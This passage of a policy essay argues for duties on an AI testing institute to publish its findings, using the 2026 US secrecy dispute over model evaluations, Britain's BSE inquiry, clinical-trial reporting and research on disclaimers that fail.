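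In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the process. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

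Congress has not had much more success. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint was about the whole department, not the AI centre specifically. In June the same committee had advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would protect the centre's reports only if it also required the centre to publish them. The latest reports, from November, describe no reversal on the framework or the centre's publications.

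### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The government has a real security argument. Officials paused the centre's reports because they feared that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report could tell an attacker which model to use and which weaknesses were still unfixed. Developers also have to trust the government with unreleased models, which foreign spies would like to steal. Budd accepted most of this and praised the NSA's expertise, but still wanted the centre to publish.

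This argument supports secrecy for the test much more strongly than for the framework. The order classifies only the test. An attacker would learn little from rules on who may take part, how the government selects partners and what happens when testers and a developer disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Protect Democracy's lawsuit makes a similar distinction. The suit asks the court to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

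Supporters of the informal reporting line argue that the centre, as a small office, needs allies close to the president who could win it more money and attention. A warning may also do more good if it reaches someone who can act on it the same day. So far the benefit is hard to see, since the centre's allocation had not grown by November and the order had given the main decisions to the NSA. An institute can also be close to government and still publish regularly, as the British institute does from inside a government department.

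Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology companies, says in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public would not know if companies were building models with harmful abilities and letting governments use them.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would reveal the tests. The extra check would take time and money, but these centres already have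 secure buildings and work for the agencies concerned.

When criteria are unpublished, people also have to guess at the motives for a decision. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, apparently because another company had reported a loophole in their safeguards. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some people suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute, though the administration's allies denied it. If the department had published its criteria, outsiders could have checked the order against them.

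### Official reassurance about BSE

The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow" disease, shows the risk of letting officials control both the evidence and what others are told about it. Government vets identified the disease in November 1986. During the first half of 1987 their managers restricted what the vets could tell outsiders, and Lord Phillips's inquiry concluded that this slowed the discovery of further cases.

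In February 1989 a committee under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Over the following years officials often cited the assessment without the warning, treating a provisional opinion as an established fact. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

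The inquiry, which reported in October 2000, accepted that ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. But playing down the risk also made the precautions seem less important to the people who had to carry them out. Slaughterhouses were supposed to remove the brain and spinal cord from every carcass, yet in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that had been approved as fit to eat. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

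Phillips recommended that the government acknowledge uncertainty and publish its advisory committees' advice along with the reasoning. Parliament had already moved towards this with the Food Standards Act 1999, which created the Food Standards Agency. The agency opened in April 2000 and answers to Parliament through health ministers, but it is not part of their department. The Act lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, and almost any other information it holds, without a minister's consent. The agency must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest, and it cannot publish what another law forbids.

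The agency may publish but does not have to. In 2014 it planned to name the supermarkets whose chickens most often carried campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. Amid industry lobbying, it released the first results in August without the names, saying it had too few samples for a fair comparison. It named the supermarkets in November. Within three years the share of chickens with the heaviest contamination fell from about one in five to well under one in ten. Producers were already changing their methods, so the fall was not due to publicity alone.

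### Rules that protect publication

A duty to publish is stronger than a power to publish, because officials can quietly decide not to use a power. Selective publication can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Turner and colleagues showed this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), which compared 74 FDA-registered trials with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51 per cent). Only 51 of the 74 appeared in journals, and 48 of those looked positive (94 per cent).

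An institute can guard against this by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even when it has to withhold the results. Readers would then know how many reports were missing. Somebody also has to enforce any duty to publish. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that only 41 per cent of 4,209 trials had met the deadline. The government had not yet fined anyone for missing it.

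Fixed release dates stop officials from delaying publication until a convenient moment. Britain's Office for National Statistics announces its release dates in advance, and since July 2017 it has not let ministers see the figures early. If an AI institute had to report within 60 days of a model's release, it would be obvious when a report was late.

Some findings need a delay before publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The deadline gives the company time to protect its users and a reason to hurry. An AI institute could apply the same rule when it finds a way round a model's safeguards. The rule would need exceptions, because no developer can repair copies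 of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Each extension should require a new decision with written reasons, because a temporary delay may otherwise never end.

An institute can publish a summary even when the details have to stay secret for years. Britain did this with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Security-cleared staff examined the equipment at a centre that Huawei paid for, and an oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a yearly report. In 2018 the board warned that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain was managing the risks, but it did not explain how to exploit the problems.

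A similar summary for an AI institute might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Between July and September the institute tested seven models. It found serious weaknesses in four, and the developers corrected three of these before release. Ministers have delayed publication of two findings until 15 January.

Publication rules do not protect a document's writers from dismissal. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on schedule and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She was less than two years into a four-year term, but the law did not stop the president from ending it early. In Britain, the Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility. This requirement makes it much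 harder to punish a forecaster for admitting an error.

Staff may also need to report that someone has suppressed a finding. Since 2012 American law has protected federal employees who report that research has been censored, if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or creates a serious danger to the public. They cannot release classified material to the press, but they can take it to an inspector general. The protection depends on an appeals board that had too few members to decide any cases between 2017 and 2022. The former officials' fear of reprisals against the AI centre's staff suggests that people do not rely on this protection.

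The table applies these devices to the American events of 2026.

| Device | What it could have changed | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | An instruction to pause all reports would have broken the law | Ignore the duty if nobody enforces it |
| Fixed release date | Congress would have known the day a report was late | Release a report with little in it |
| Limited delay for sensitive findings | The pause would have ended unless officials justified an extension | Extend it repeatedly |
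| Published summary of secret work | The public would know how many models had serious weaknesses | Write the summary vaguely |
| Protected term for the director | Burns could have challenged his removal after four days | Leave the post empty or appoint an acting director |
| Protection for staff | Staff could have reported suppressed findings with less fear | Leave the appeals board without members |

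A duty to publish, with a limited delay allowed, would probably have made the most difference. It would have allowed for the security concerns while forcing officials to explain the pause. The other devices mainly make that duty harder to evade. If a British institute has no statute of its own, ministers could start by publishing a protocol that commits them to release dates, though a later minister could withdraw it.

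### When people treat a test as approval

Publication creates a different problem, because companies and customers can read more into a test than it shows. In July 2026 Google announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. That access allowed officials to examine the model, but it doesn't show that the model did well. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June, the government worked with the company on the models' security before they returned to the market, and a customer could easily conclude from this that officials had cleared them.

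Even *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy's critique of the process, refers to models "approved by the government", although the order does not provide for approval. Buyers may be confused too. A power company that gets early access as a "trusted partner" knows that the government helped to choose the company, and may assume that the government has also vouched for the model.

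People can also misread the government's silence. The Brennan Center points out that a developer could apparently release a model over the testers' objections, but would risk legal and financial trouble. If a model comes out after 30 days and nobody in government complains, customers may take that as consent, even though the testers might have run out of time.

American securities law has dealt with this problem since the 1930s. A company that sells shares to the public normally has to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff may review it. The SEC checks disclosure and does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. It is illegal to tell a buyer that the SEC's action or inaction amounts to approval. The front of the prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved the shares and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

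NIST, the parent of the American AI centre, forbids customers from using its calibrations and tests to suggest that it endorses a product or guarantees later performance. A result applies only to the particular item at the time of the test. That limit would suit AI models well, since developers update them often. But NIST wrote these rules for measuring instruments, and it is unclear whether they cover AI.

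British consumer law bans traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product. The ban would not cover a developer that truthfully advertised a model as "tested by the AI Security Institute" and let buyers wrongly conclude that the institute had approved it. It also protects consumers rather than the businesses and public bodies that buy many AI systems.

Rules like these do not prevent every exaggeration. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enabled Software in and as Medical Devices* (Clark et al., 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with the FDA's records. For 15 devices, the company's claims about AI clearly went beyond what the FDA had cleared, and another eight were debatable. The researchers could check this because the FDA's records are public.

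### Do disclaimers work?

American dietary supplements are the most familiar test of a disclaimer. Since 1994, manufacturers have been allowed to claim without FDA approval that a product "supports" some part of the body, provided the label states that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. In a 2002 Harris poll, 59 per cent of adults still believed that a government agency had to approve supplements before sale.

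Experiments have been similarly discouraging. *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* (Dodge and Kaufman, 2007) found that the disclaimer did not change people's views of a supplement's safety or effectiveness. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and gave their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. Someone who assumes that the government checks everything on a pharmacy shelf may not notice a standard sentence in small print, or may not see why it matters.

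Stronger wording can help. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) reports a test of warnings in advertisements for investment funds. The usual warning, that past performance does not guarantee future results, had no effect on people's expectations or willingness to invest. A warning that high returns generally do not last worked much better. Readers already know that something might go wrong, which is all the usual warning tells them, but the stronger one corrects the particular belief that the advertisement encourages.

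For an AI institute, "this test is not an endorsement" resembles the weaker warning. A more useful statement would be "the institute got past this model's safeguards in six hours and has no power to stop its release". Nobody appears to have tested such wording on people who buy AI systems, and professional buyers may read more carefully than shoppers do. The institute could test it by showing procurement officers different versions and asking what they think the safeguard test established.

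The institute could also write conditions into its access agreements with developers. A developer that mentioned a test in its marketing would have to name the version and date, report the most serious weakness found and link to the full result. If a developer broke the agreement, a prompt public correction would be a better penalty than refusing to test its next model, which would deny ministers an early view of that model and might not bother the developer. A minister who can block the institute's reports could also block corrections, so the duty to publish should cover both.
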